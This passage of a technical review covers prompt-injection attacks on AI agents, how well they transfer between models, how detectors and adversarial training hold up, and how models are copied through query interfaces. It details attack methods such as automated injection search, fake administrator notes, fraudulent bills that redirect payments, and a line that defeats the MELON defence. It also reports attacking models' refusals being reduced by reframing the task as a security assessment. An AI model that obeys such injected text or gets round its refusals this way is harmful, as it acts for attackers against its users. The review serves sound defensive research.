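An attacker can also ask a language model to write the injection, show it the result, and ask for a better one. Hofer and colleagues used one such method, TAP ("tree of attacks with pruning"). An attacking model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, writes three different injections. A smaller model reads the agent's response to each and scores it from 1 to 10 for how inclined the agent seemed to obey. The attacking model then writes three variations on each injection, the software keeps the eight best candidates, and the process repeats to a depth of at most five. TAP doesn't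 need access to the target's weights.

They tried both methods on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in 44.6% of attempts and GCG in 23.0%. TAP was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours per attack compared with 1.5 for GCG, although that comparison leaves out the hardware that ran GPT-5.

TAP also relies on a stand-in objective, the judge's score, which isn't very accurate. On Qwen3-4B, only 52% of the attacks that the judge passed had worked, though the judge never rejected a successful attack.

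The attacking models also sometimes refused to help. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the attacker without special precautions, about 47% of failed searches ended in some kind of refusal. In a few cases, the model wrote a correctly formatted injection that warned the agent not to trust it. Describing the work as a defensive security assessment and changing the scoring together cut the share to about 23%.

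The successful injections were written in ordinary language, unlike GCG's gibberish. Against Qwen3-4B, imitating an urgent message from an administrator was often enough. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders and carried on with the user's task. The few injections that worked on it resembled the document the agent was supposed to read, or presented the attacker's action as a step required to finish the user's task. Many others failed because GPT-5 stopped to ask the user for more details.

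Attackers can also train a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for attempts that work and adjusts its weights to make similar attempts more likely. The attacking model can be small, and the only feedback it needs is whether each attempt succeeded, so the method works on models whose weights are secret. One such attacker, RL-HAMMER, got injections past GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 in 2025. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that attacks trained on one model work reasonably well on others, but that the trained attacker tends to produce many versions of the same idea.

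People are the remaining source of attacks, and in 2025 Nasr and colleagues found that they were still more effective than the automated methods. But by the autumn of 2026, attacks people had written for a public competition rarely worked on the newest models. Kurakin's group at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether this meant the problem was nearly solved.

### A swarm of attackers

Kurakin and colleagues built an attacker from a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams of two. Each team starts with a different strategy, described in plain language, from a database of approaches that have worked before. An agent proposes an injection, sees the target's response and the score, and tries again. The agents can read a list of the best injections found so far, leave notes for their teammates and read summaries of the other teams' notes. Each agent may test 20 injections, so the swarm has at most 320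 tries per scenario, 1/800 of GCG's usual number of evaluations. This comparison makes the swarm look more efficient than it is, because a strong language model has to think about each try.

Kurakin and colleagues tested it on 100 artificial scenarios, built from 249 simulated tools in 53 areas of use. In one, a user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants it to record a set of blood-pressure readings. The attacker's goals were random tool calls unrelated to the user's request. Most were harmless, because the researchers wanted to test whether a model can ignore instructions from the wrong source, rather than whether it recognises a dangerous action.

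An attack counted only if the target called the right tool with nearly all the right values. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, ran the swarm.

| Target model | Scenarios broken within 150 tries | Scenarios broken within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
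| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The last three are recent models with openly available weights.

Attack success depended heavily on the strength of the attacking model. When any of the three Flash models ran the swarm, it broke Gemini 4 Argon in none of the scenarios within 150 tries. When Argon ran the swarm against itself, it succeeded in 13% of them. A test with last year's attacker would have found no successful attacks.

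In another experiment, Kurakin and colleagues started with an empty database and let the swarm add each new successful strategy as it went from one scenario to the next. With Argon as the attacker and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, the swarm broke 95% of scenarios within 150 tries, compared with 65% when the database stayed empty. An attacker who targets many users of the same model could learn in the same way.

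These figures come from synthetic scenarios, and a model that records a stranger's blood-pressure readings might still refuse to wire money. Google had also switched off the protections that normally surround its models. In a smaller test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with those protections on and GLM-5.3 as the attacker, the swarm broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 scenarios within 25 tries. The two tests differ in their goals, protections, attacker and number of tries, so it is unclear which of these differences accounts for the drop from 99% to under 8%.

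### Building a substitute

All of these searches need repeated access to the target. An attacker with little or no access can instead prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers.

For classifiers, the best-known demonstration is by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). The attacker can send inputs to the target and see the labels, but knows neither its design nor its training data. The attack runs like this:

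1. Collect a small set of inputs of the right kind, such as handwritten digits, and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a substitute network on those labels.
3. For each input, use the substitute's gradients to find the direction in which its answer changes fastest, and make a new input a short way along that direction.
4. Ask the target to label the new inputs, add them to the set, and train the substitute again.
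5. After several rounds, make adversarial examples on the substitute with any gradient method and send them to the target.

If each input yields one new input, the set doubles every round, so 100 images of digits become 6,400 after six rounds. The queries go near the places where the label changes, because they are most informative there. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) explains that the substitute doesn't have to be especially accurate, as long as its boundaries between labels lie close to the target's.

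The target, a network hosted by MetaMind, mislabelled 84.24% of the resulting adversarial examples. Against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, the rates were 96.19% and 88.94%. Only the substitute needs gradients, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the method also fooled decision trees, which have none. These tests used handwritten digits, which are among the easiest images to classify, but they showed that keeping a classifier's weights secret was a poor defence if anybody could query it.

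### GCG on other people's models

An attacker usually doesn't have to build a substitute for the target language model, because many open models can be downloaded. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested them on the commercial chatbots of 2023 with 388 harmful requests.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
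|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One suffix, optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Several suffixes, counting any success | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

People usually quote the bottom row, where the attacker had several tries at each request. For PaLM 2, the attacker also got eight responses per try. The results are still striking, because the attack strings were gibberish and were developed without using the models they worked on.

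Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, Vicuna was a substitute much like Papernot's, except that somebody else had already queried the target. This can't be the full explanation, since the same suffixes also worked on Google's PaLM 2. Zou and colleagues also found that late in a run, the suffix worked less and less well on other models, even though the loss on the open models was still falling slightly.

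The wording of a request mattered at least as much as the suffix. A member of Zou's group spent up to 30 seconds rephrasing each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded.

Later tests on agents found much narrower transfer. Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models, using 20 combinations of task and goal. Injections optimised for one task at a time succeeded in 61.3% of attempts on Qwen3-4B itself, 22% to 25% on larger models from the same family, and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, with 1.9% for these injections but 7.7% for those optimised across many tasks.

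This experiment differed from the 2023 one in three ways. Hofer and colleagues optimised their attacks on one model, while Zou's group had used up to four at once, and Hofer's group acknowledges that using more might help. Their attacks also had to produce a working function call, which is harder than getting a compliant answer. And developers had had more than two years to train their models against GCG and similar attacks. The 2023 figures are accurate for the models tested then, but they are a poor guide to how well a gibberish suffix will work against a current agent.

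### Attacks that people wrote

The best evidence on whether attacks transfer between agents comes from two public competitions that the company Gray Swan AI ran with government institutes and AI developers. Participants wrote attacks by hand against agents whose model names were hidden.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Some participants played a malicious user, while others planted text in content that the agent would read. Attacks using planted text had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks by a malicious user.

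The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. After 10 to 100 attacks per scenario, most models had broken their rules in nearly every scenario. This was also true of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition, so nobody had written attacks for them. Attacks transferred most easily between models from the same developer. Attacks that worked on more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones.

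*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition, limited to planted text. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. For example, a marketing email might get an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

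These attackers had advantages that a real one would lack. They saw the whole conversation before writing anything and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. But they had only one message in which to trigger the call.

To test transfer, Dziemian and colleagues picked 2,679 successful attacks and ran each on every model. Only 44 of these had originally succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5, but those 44 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded on GPT-5 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus, where the rate was at most 5%. Attacks that had succeeded on the open model Qwen3 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and never on Opus.

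The attacks transferred well from the models that were hardest to attack to the easiest, and badly in the other direction. This is nearly the reverse of what made substitute models useful against classifiers, where Papernot's attacker developed attacks on a homemade model and then used them to fool a commercial one. Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack strong enough to beat thorough safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Testing on a hard target may also just filter out the weaker attacks, whatever makes the rest strong.

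Some of the apparent transfer is probably an artefact of the competition. Participants could adapt an idea that had worked on one model for use on the next, so the attacks recorded against different models were not independent. For example, one participant submitted all 63 successful attacks based on a template that placed the agent inside a simulation with its own control panel. Those attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models.

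Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. Hofer and colleagues cite these in support of their own finding. But the organisers released only these 95 attacks from their collection, so they don't show what proportion of attacks on Qwen fail on other models. The transfer rates of 0% and 1% on the two Claude models are better evidence.

### What a small open model can predict

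Researchers often test attacks on small open models because these take little compute to run and their gradients are available. Success rates on these models don't carry over to frontier models. In Hofer's experiments, the same method with the same attacking model succeeded in about 45% of attempts on Qwen3-4B and under 5% on GPT-5. The attacks that worked on Qwen3-4B used fake administrators, while those that worked on GPT-5 used plausible invoices, so a defender who studied only Qwen3-4B would have looked for the wrong attacks on GPT-5.

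A model's resistance to attack seems to depend more on how its developer trained it than on its size or general capability. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are among the strongest open models of 2026, and the swarm broke them in practically every scenario. Among the 13 models in the second competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between general capability and attack success rate (−0.31), which could easily be chance. A result on a small model is therefore a better guide to larger models from the same developer than to another developer's models of any size.

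A small model can still show that a kind of attack is possible, and may help compare methods. Hofer's comparison of GCG with TAP was fair only on the open model, because on GPT-5 TAP could be run directly but GCG had to rely on transfer.

Poor transfer from small models protects a frontier agent only against attackers who can't query the frontier model. Most can, because the developers sell access to it, but they still can't see the victim's inbox or request. To find out how much that hinders them, Hofer and colleagues used TAP to write injections that had to work across 18 combinations of tasks and goals in mail, banking and Slack. On Qwen3-4B, these injections worked almost as well on travel bookings, which the search had not included. On GPT-5, they worked on new combinations within the original three areas but never on travel. Knowing roughly what the agent is used for seems to have helped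 the attacker a good deal against the stronger model.

Old attacks also become a poor test of new models. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from the second competition now work on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Yet when the swarm searched for new attacks, it got Gemini 4 Argon to make the wrong tool call in 34 of 100 scenarios. Part of that difference may come from the swarm's harmless goals, which a model has less reason to resist. But the saved attacks could not have revealed the weakness, because they were written for other models.

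## Detectors and adversarial training when the attacker adapts

Saved attacks are an even worse test of a defence than of a model, because the defence's developers have usually seen them. Researchers on image classifiers learned this over several years of publishing defences and breaking each other's.

### How defences for images failed

A detector for adversarial images is itself a classifier, which labels each image as natural or altered. Write D(x) for its score and t for the score at which it raises an alarm. The attacker then needs a change d that satisfies

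$$f(x+d)\neq y,\qquad D(x+d)<t,\qquad \|d\|\le\epsilon .$$

Fooling a classifier and its detector together is harder than fooling the classifier alone, but an attacker who has the gradients of both models can search for an input that fools both. In a 2017 paper, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten detection methods. Nasr and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that one altered image can fool both a classifier and its detector.

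The following year, Carlini and Wagner, with Anish Athalye, described a different failure, which they called obfuscated gradients. Such a defence leaves the classifier's mistakes in place but spoils the gradient that attacks use to find them. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the classifier sees it. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent doesn't move, which makes the defence appear perfect. But an attacker can leave out the rounding when calculating the gradient, then apply the resulting change to the real system. Raising a pixel from 100 to 108, for example, changes its rounded value from 96 to 112, so the defence doubles the attacker's change.

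*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that many image defences that had withstood fixed attacks broke under attacks adapted to them. It adds that in 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and others used stronger adaptive attacks to break thirteen defences that their inventors had already tested with adaptive attacks. A failed attack may only mean that the attacker gave up early, and people testing a defence they have just built have an obvious reason to do so.

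### Training on attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks until it answers correctly in spite of them. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+d),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights. The inner part is the attacker's problem from before, and the outer part is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep the average loss low despite the attack. In practice, the defender attacks the current model on a batch of images using projected gradient descent, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and repeats the process with the updated model.

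The defender has to repeat the attack during training because the most harmful change to the inputs depends on the model's weights. Take a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and an attacker who may move each input by ε. With weights of 1 and −1, the most harmful change, lowering x₁ and raising x₂, reduces the score by 2ε. A defender who trains only on that change could end up with weights of 1 and 1. The old change then has no effect because its two halves cancel, so a test with the old attack would make the defense look completely successful. But lowering both inputs now reduces the score by 2ε, so the model is as vulnerable as before.

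Nasr and colleagues report that real image classifiers trained on weak or pre-computed attacks also failed quickly against adaptive ones. Only training that kept searching for new attacks made classifiers meaningfully robust, and only against the kind of attack used in training.

The inner search for attacks in adversarial training takes much more computation on language models than on image classifiers, and there is no ε that defines which texts it should cover. Developers therefore usually collect a large set of attacks and then train on them, an approach that failed on image classifiers.

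### Twelve defences for language models

In 2025, Qiusi Zhan and colleagues published an early test of agent defences, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. According to Ma and colleagues, Zhan's team ran four variants of GCG against eight defences, mostly simple prompts and filters, and got high success rates fairly consistently. The attacks needed the model's weights, so the results provide little evidence about agents whose weights are secret.

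Nasr and colleagues attacked a wider range of defences later that year. All their attacks repeat the same cycle: propose some text, score the result, keep the best candidates, and use them to write new ones. The proposals came from four sources:

- Gradients, in the form of GCG, which they used on only one defence and consider unreliable on text.
- Reinforcement learning. An attacking model gets five attempts per session, with the system's response and a score after each.
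- Evolutionary search. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attacks eight at a time, and a second model scores the results from 1 to 10.
- People, more than 500 of them, in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The group chose the attack that seemed most promising for each defence. The table gives the success rate of the best automated attack. Where a defence works with any model, the figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

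| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text with special delimiters | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injection | Every case tested |
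| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 94% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 89% |

Nasr and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the defences, because they tested the defences on different tasks. It is more informative to compare each figure with the near-zero rates that most of the developers had reported. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time; the evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time.

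For the two prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues contrast attack success rates "as low as 1%" under a fixed attack with rates above 95% under a search that adapts to the defence. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign's model, which its developers had already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly helped even against the fixed attack, which succeeded 28% of the time with it and 30% with no defence. Prompt Sandwiching lowered the rate to 21%.

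A low success rate for a static attack may also be due to the model alone. The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence tested on that model with the same attack would have got a perfect score. Evolutionary search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases. GPT-5 Mini was still the hardest target, and with Spotlighting or PIGuard the search succeeded only about half the time. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have closed the gap, but they did not test this.

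The successful attacks show why these defences fail. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's request, so the attack presented the attacker's actions as steps the agent had to complete before it could fulfil that request. One attack that evaded the Protect AI detector was a short note about company policy, worded as an office administrator might write it, which said that anyone who rescheduled a meeting had to log the change by deleting a certain file.

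MELON relies on the attacker not knowing how it works. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with one to summarise what the tools returned, and raises an alarm if the second run makes any of the same tool calls, since those can't have come from the user's request. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search got past MELON in 76% of cases without a description of the defence. When the researchers described it to the attacking model, the model added a line telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the injected instructions. The second run then stopped repeating the injected tool calls, and the attack's success rate rose to 95%.

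### People against the search

Participants in the competition had to get an AgentDojo agent to take a particular action. They could watch its reasoning and tool calls, but didn't know whether a defence was running. Shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged participants to keep improving attacks that already worked. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

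The competition and the evolutionary search shared 29 scenarios. The search broke 69% of them within 800 queries, while the human participants together broke all 29. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

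In 2025, the search was about as good as a skilled individual at breaking defences, but a crowd of attackers could still break a defence that survived it. Kurakin's swarm has since become much better than the public at attacking new models, although it requires a frontier model.

### Why PIGuard scored 0%, 28% and 71%

PIGuard resisted attacks best among the detectors that Nasr's group tested. Ma and colleagues tested it again with AutoDojo, a benchmark they built that generates new injections for each combination of agent and defence. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is given a ranking of earlier injections, generates possible reasons why they worked or failed, and writes a new one. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases.

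That is well below the 71% that Nasr's group had found, and the two tests differed in several ways:

| | Nasr and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search budget | Up to 800 queries per scenario | Six new injections per target, each tried on several user requests |
| What the attacker learns | The detector's verdict and score, and the agent's responses | How many times the injection worked |
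| What the injection must do | Work on one user's request | Work on as many requests as possible |
| Agent's model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini |
| Tasks | Slack, travel, office work | Slack, travel, banking |

A larger attack budget seems to explain little of the gap, at least at the scale Ma and colleagues tested. Allowing twelve injections instead of six raised the success rate to 30.8%. Giving the attacker PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure lowered it to 23.4%, because the attacking model focused on evading the detector and wrote text that no longer persuaded the agent.

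The choice of tasks makes the gap look smaller than it is. More than half of the banking attacks got past PIGuard, but Nasr's group left banking out. On Slack and travel alone, AutoDojo's rate falls to about 11%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from requiring one text to work for many users. When Ma and colleagues let the attacker see which requests each injection had worked on, its success rate on travel tasks rose from 8.6% to 15.7%.

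The success rate also depended on the agent's model. On four other models, AutoDojo got past PIGuard in 0.8% to 10.5% of cases, so 28% is the highest of the five rates. Which figure is most relevant depends on the attacker. Someone who posts a fake hotel review and waits to see what happens is in much the same position as AutoDojo. Anyone can install PIGuard, and an attacker who has their own copy of the detector is closer to Nasr's group.

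One of AutoDojo's successful attacks shows a difficulty that image detectors don't have. The user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker controls the file that contains it. In AgentDojo's fixed attack, the file includes a request for a transfer, addressed to the "AI assistant" and written as if it came from the user. PIGuard removed nearly all of it. AutoDojo instead wrote a bill with a verification fee of 0.01, the attacker's account as the payee, and a notice that the payment details had changed. PIGuard let the whole bill through, and the agent paid it.

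An adversarial image of a cat still shows a cat, so the classifier's answer is wrong, and a better detector might notice something odd in the pixels. The bill in AutoDojo contains nothing odd. It is an attack because the account belongs to the attacker, which a detector can't tell from the text. Training PIGuard on such bills might teach it to block them, but it would then block real bills as well.

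Detectors therefore did worst when the user left decisions to the text. Ma and colleagues grouped users' requests by how much they specified. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had spelled out the whole task, 31.1% when the agent had to look up details such as the amount, and 54.2% when the user had told it to do whatever a document said. The last figure rests on only 24 cases, but the increase is what one would expect. Ma and colleagues doubt that any defence that only inspects text can withstand an attacker who can respond to it. They found that software restricting where the values in a tool call may come from resisted attacks best.

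### What an imperfect detector is worth

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Static tests are a useful measure of how well a detector stops these attacks. For example, PIGuard will probably catch a well-known injection copied from the internet.

Detectors also increase the number of queries an attack needs. In the scenarios that the evolutionary search eventually broke on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. This difference hardly matters to an attacker with a private copy of the system. It matters more if each attempt has to go to a real victim, who may become suspicious. AutoDojo's attacker was more limited but still adaptive, and PIGuard lowered its success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 34.7% to 4.6%.

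Detectors can sharply reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, even when no attack is present. With PIGuard on and no attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of AgentDojo's tasks, down from 74%. Ma and colleagues measured a similar drop on a newer and stronger model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, from 89.5% to 54.4%. PromptGuard lowered Gemini's completion rate by only about two percentage points, but it stopped hardly any of the fixed attacks.

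The loss of performance varies with the model and the set-up. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, found that PIGuard did not reduce Qwen3-4B's performance on harmless tasks at all. Under attack, though, the share of users' tasks that the agent finished fell from 44% to 34%, because PIGuard discarded whole documents, including the parts the agent needed. That might be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop an agent from reading certain emails.

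### More attacks, weaker defence

Training the agent itself avoids this problem in principle, since a well-trained agent could ignore the attacker's sentence and still use the rest of the email. Developers commonly run an automated attacker, save every injection that works, and train the agent on them. He et al. tested whether more successful attackers supply better training material and found that they often don't.

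The researchers compared two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, RL-HAMMER and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-HAMMER succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained fresh copies of the model on each attacker's injections in two ways. In imitation training, the model learns to copy what it would have done without the injection. In reward training, it acts freely and earns a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They did the same with Llama 3.1 8B.

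Each trained agent then faced three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three attacks worked on. Its last column is for a third attacker, which He and colleagues designed.

| Agent and training | RL-HAMMER's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
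| Llama 3.1 8B, reward | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four tests. Two of those three results are differences of one or two tasks, which could easily be chance, and on Llama PISmith's collection was only 7% larger than RL-HAMMER's. Most of the evidence comes from the eight-task gap on Qwen. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that the researchers picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the figures describe tasks already known to be vulnerable. The experiment shows that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but it is too small to show that bigger collections are usually worse.

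He and colleagues think repetition is the likely cause. Once an attacking model finds a trick that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, it gets the most reward by using it everywhere. Both attackers had rewards or settings meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording. RL-HAMMER's developers had reported that their model met the variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

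Their own attacker gets an extra reward for new strategies. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, and the software condenses these descriptions into a list of basic strategies. For every new injection, another model rates from 0 to 1 how well the strategies on the list explain it. If E is that rating, and s is 1 when the attack worked and 0 when it didn't, the extra reward is

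$$r = s\,(1-E).$$

A successful attack scores only 0.1 if the list explains it almost fully (E = 0.9), but 0.9 if the list hardly explains it (E = 0.1). Gibberish scores nothing, even though the list doesn't explain it, because it doesn't work as an attack. The software keeps updating the list, so a new trick soon stops scoring well.

This attacker produced the largest collection, 8,299 injections on Qwen3-4B, and training on it gave the strongest defence in all four tests. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself. The result fits the idea that variety is what matters, but nobody has compared the model's ratings of the strategies with human judgement, and He and colleagues don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

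The imitation-trained agents look safer in the table partly because they abandon more of their work, which gives an attacker fewer chances to misdirect them. Llama 3.1 8B completed 40% of harmless tasks before training and about 16% after imitation training on either the RL-HAMMER or the PISmith collection.

### Gains against attackers who adapt

He and colleagues also changed how the agent learns. They train it to make two checks before acting: whether the text it has just read contains instructions, and whether each tool call it plans serves the user's request. They also give feedback on individual tokens, because a single reward at the end can't distinguish an agent that obeyed the attacker from one that stopped too early. During training, the software knows exactly where the injection is. It calculates how likely the agent would have been to write each token y if told to ignore the injection,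 and how likely if told to obey it:

$$r(y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{p(y \mid \text{told to obey it})}$$

If the attacker's account number has a probability of 0.02 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, r is about −3, and training makes that token less likely. Tokens that belong to the user's task get a positive r.

They tested the finished agents with TAP and with the evolutionary search from Nasr's group, allowing about 250 attempts on each of the same 40 tasks. They compared the agents with MetaSecAlign and SecOPD, another training method from 2026.

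| Model | Training against injection | Broken by TAP | Broken by evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 3 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MetaSecAlign | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 6 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 1 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's own | 20 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
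| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's own, then PIPETTE | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the two larger models, these differences are too big to be due to chance. The agents also stayed useful. Qwen3.6-27B completed 94% of harmless tasks before training, 93% after PIPETTE's training, and 85% after SecOPD's.

The attackers in He's test were weak, though. A model with four billion parameters wrote the attacks without information about how the defence worked, so it could adapt only by trial and error. It broke MetaSecAlign on 5 of 40 tasks. When Nasr's group ran the same kind of search with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attacks broke MetaSecAlign in 96% of cases. The attacking model is probably a large part of the difference, but the two groups also used different versions of MetaSecAlign, and the smaller version runs on a model that often fails to complete any task, including the attacker's.

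PIPETTE also collects all its attacks against the original agent and then trains once. This is adversarial training on pre-computed attacks, which failed on image classifiers. It may work better here because the attacks are more varied, or it may only look better because no strong attacker has tested the trained agent. He and colleagues acknowledge that a single round can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the trained agent. They also doubt that a second round would be easy, because an attacker that rarely succeeds has little to learn from.

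Google and OpenAI train their commercial agents on attacks that their own automated attackers find. Shi's group did not expect such training alone to remove Gemini's vulnerability. Consistent with that, Kurakin's swarm still broke Gemini 4 Argon in some scenarios in 2026, though it broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in far more. This is better evidence of progress than any result on small models, because the attacker was a frontier model. It doesn't show how much of the progress came from adversarial training, since Argon is also more capable than 3.6 Flash.

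## Copying a model through its query interface

Some attackers want to copy a model, unlike those described so far, who wanted it to give a wrong answer or take an unwanted action. A company that sells access to a model can keep the weights secret, but it has to return answers, and every answer reveals something about the weights.

How much it reveals depends on the kind of model. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, is a linear classifier that adds a constant called the bias to its score and converts the total into a probability:

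$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

The services that Florian Tramèr and colleagues studied in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* returned this probability, as a confidence value, along with the label. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b .$$

The attacker chose x and received p, so each query yields one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries will almost always be enough to solve for them. With two features, it takes three queries:

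| Input | Confidence returned | ln(p/(1−p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | b = 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.953 | 3 | w₁ + b = 3, so w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | w₂ + b = 0, so w₂ = −1 |

The attacker can now work out the model's answer to any other input, such as 0.881 for (1, 1), without paying for another query.

On Amazon's service, Tramèr's group copied a model that recognised handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. BigML's decision trees needed a different method. A decision tree checks one feature at a time, and its confidence value depends only on the path the input took, so the value nearly identifies the path. The attacker changes a feature, sees whether the path changes, and gradually maps the tree. The slower of the two trees took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes. At the 50 cents per 1,000 queries that Google then charged as a minimum, that would have cost about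 two dollars. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. (The researchers had trained the originals themselves, in their own accounts.)

An obvious countermeasure is to return only the label, without confidence scores. Tramèr's group could still make copies that matched the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, but for some kinds of model they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

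### Accuracy and fidelity

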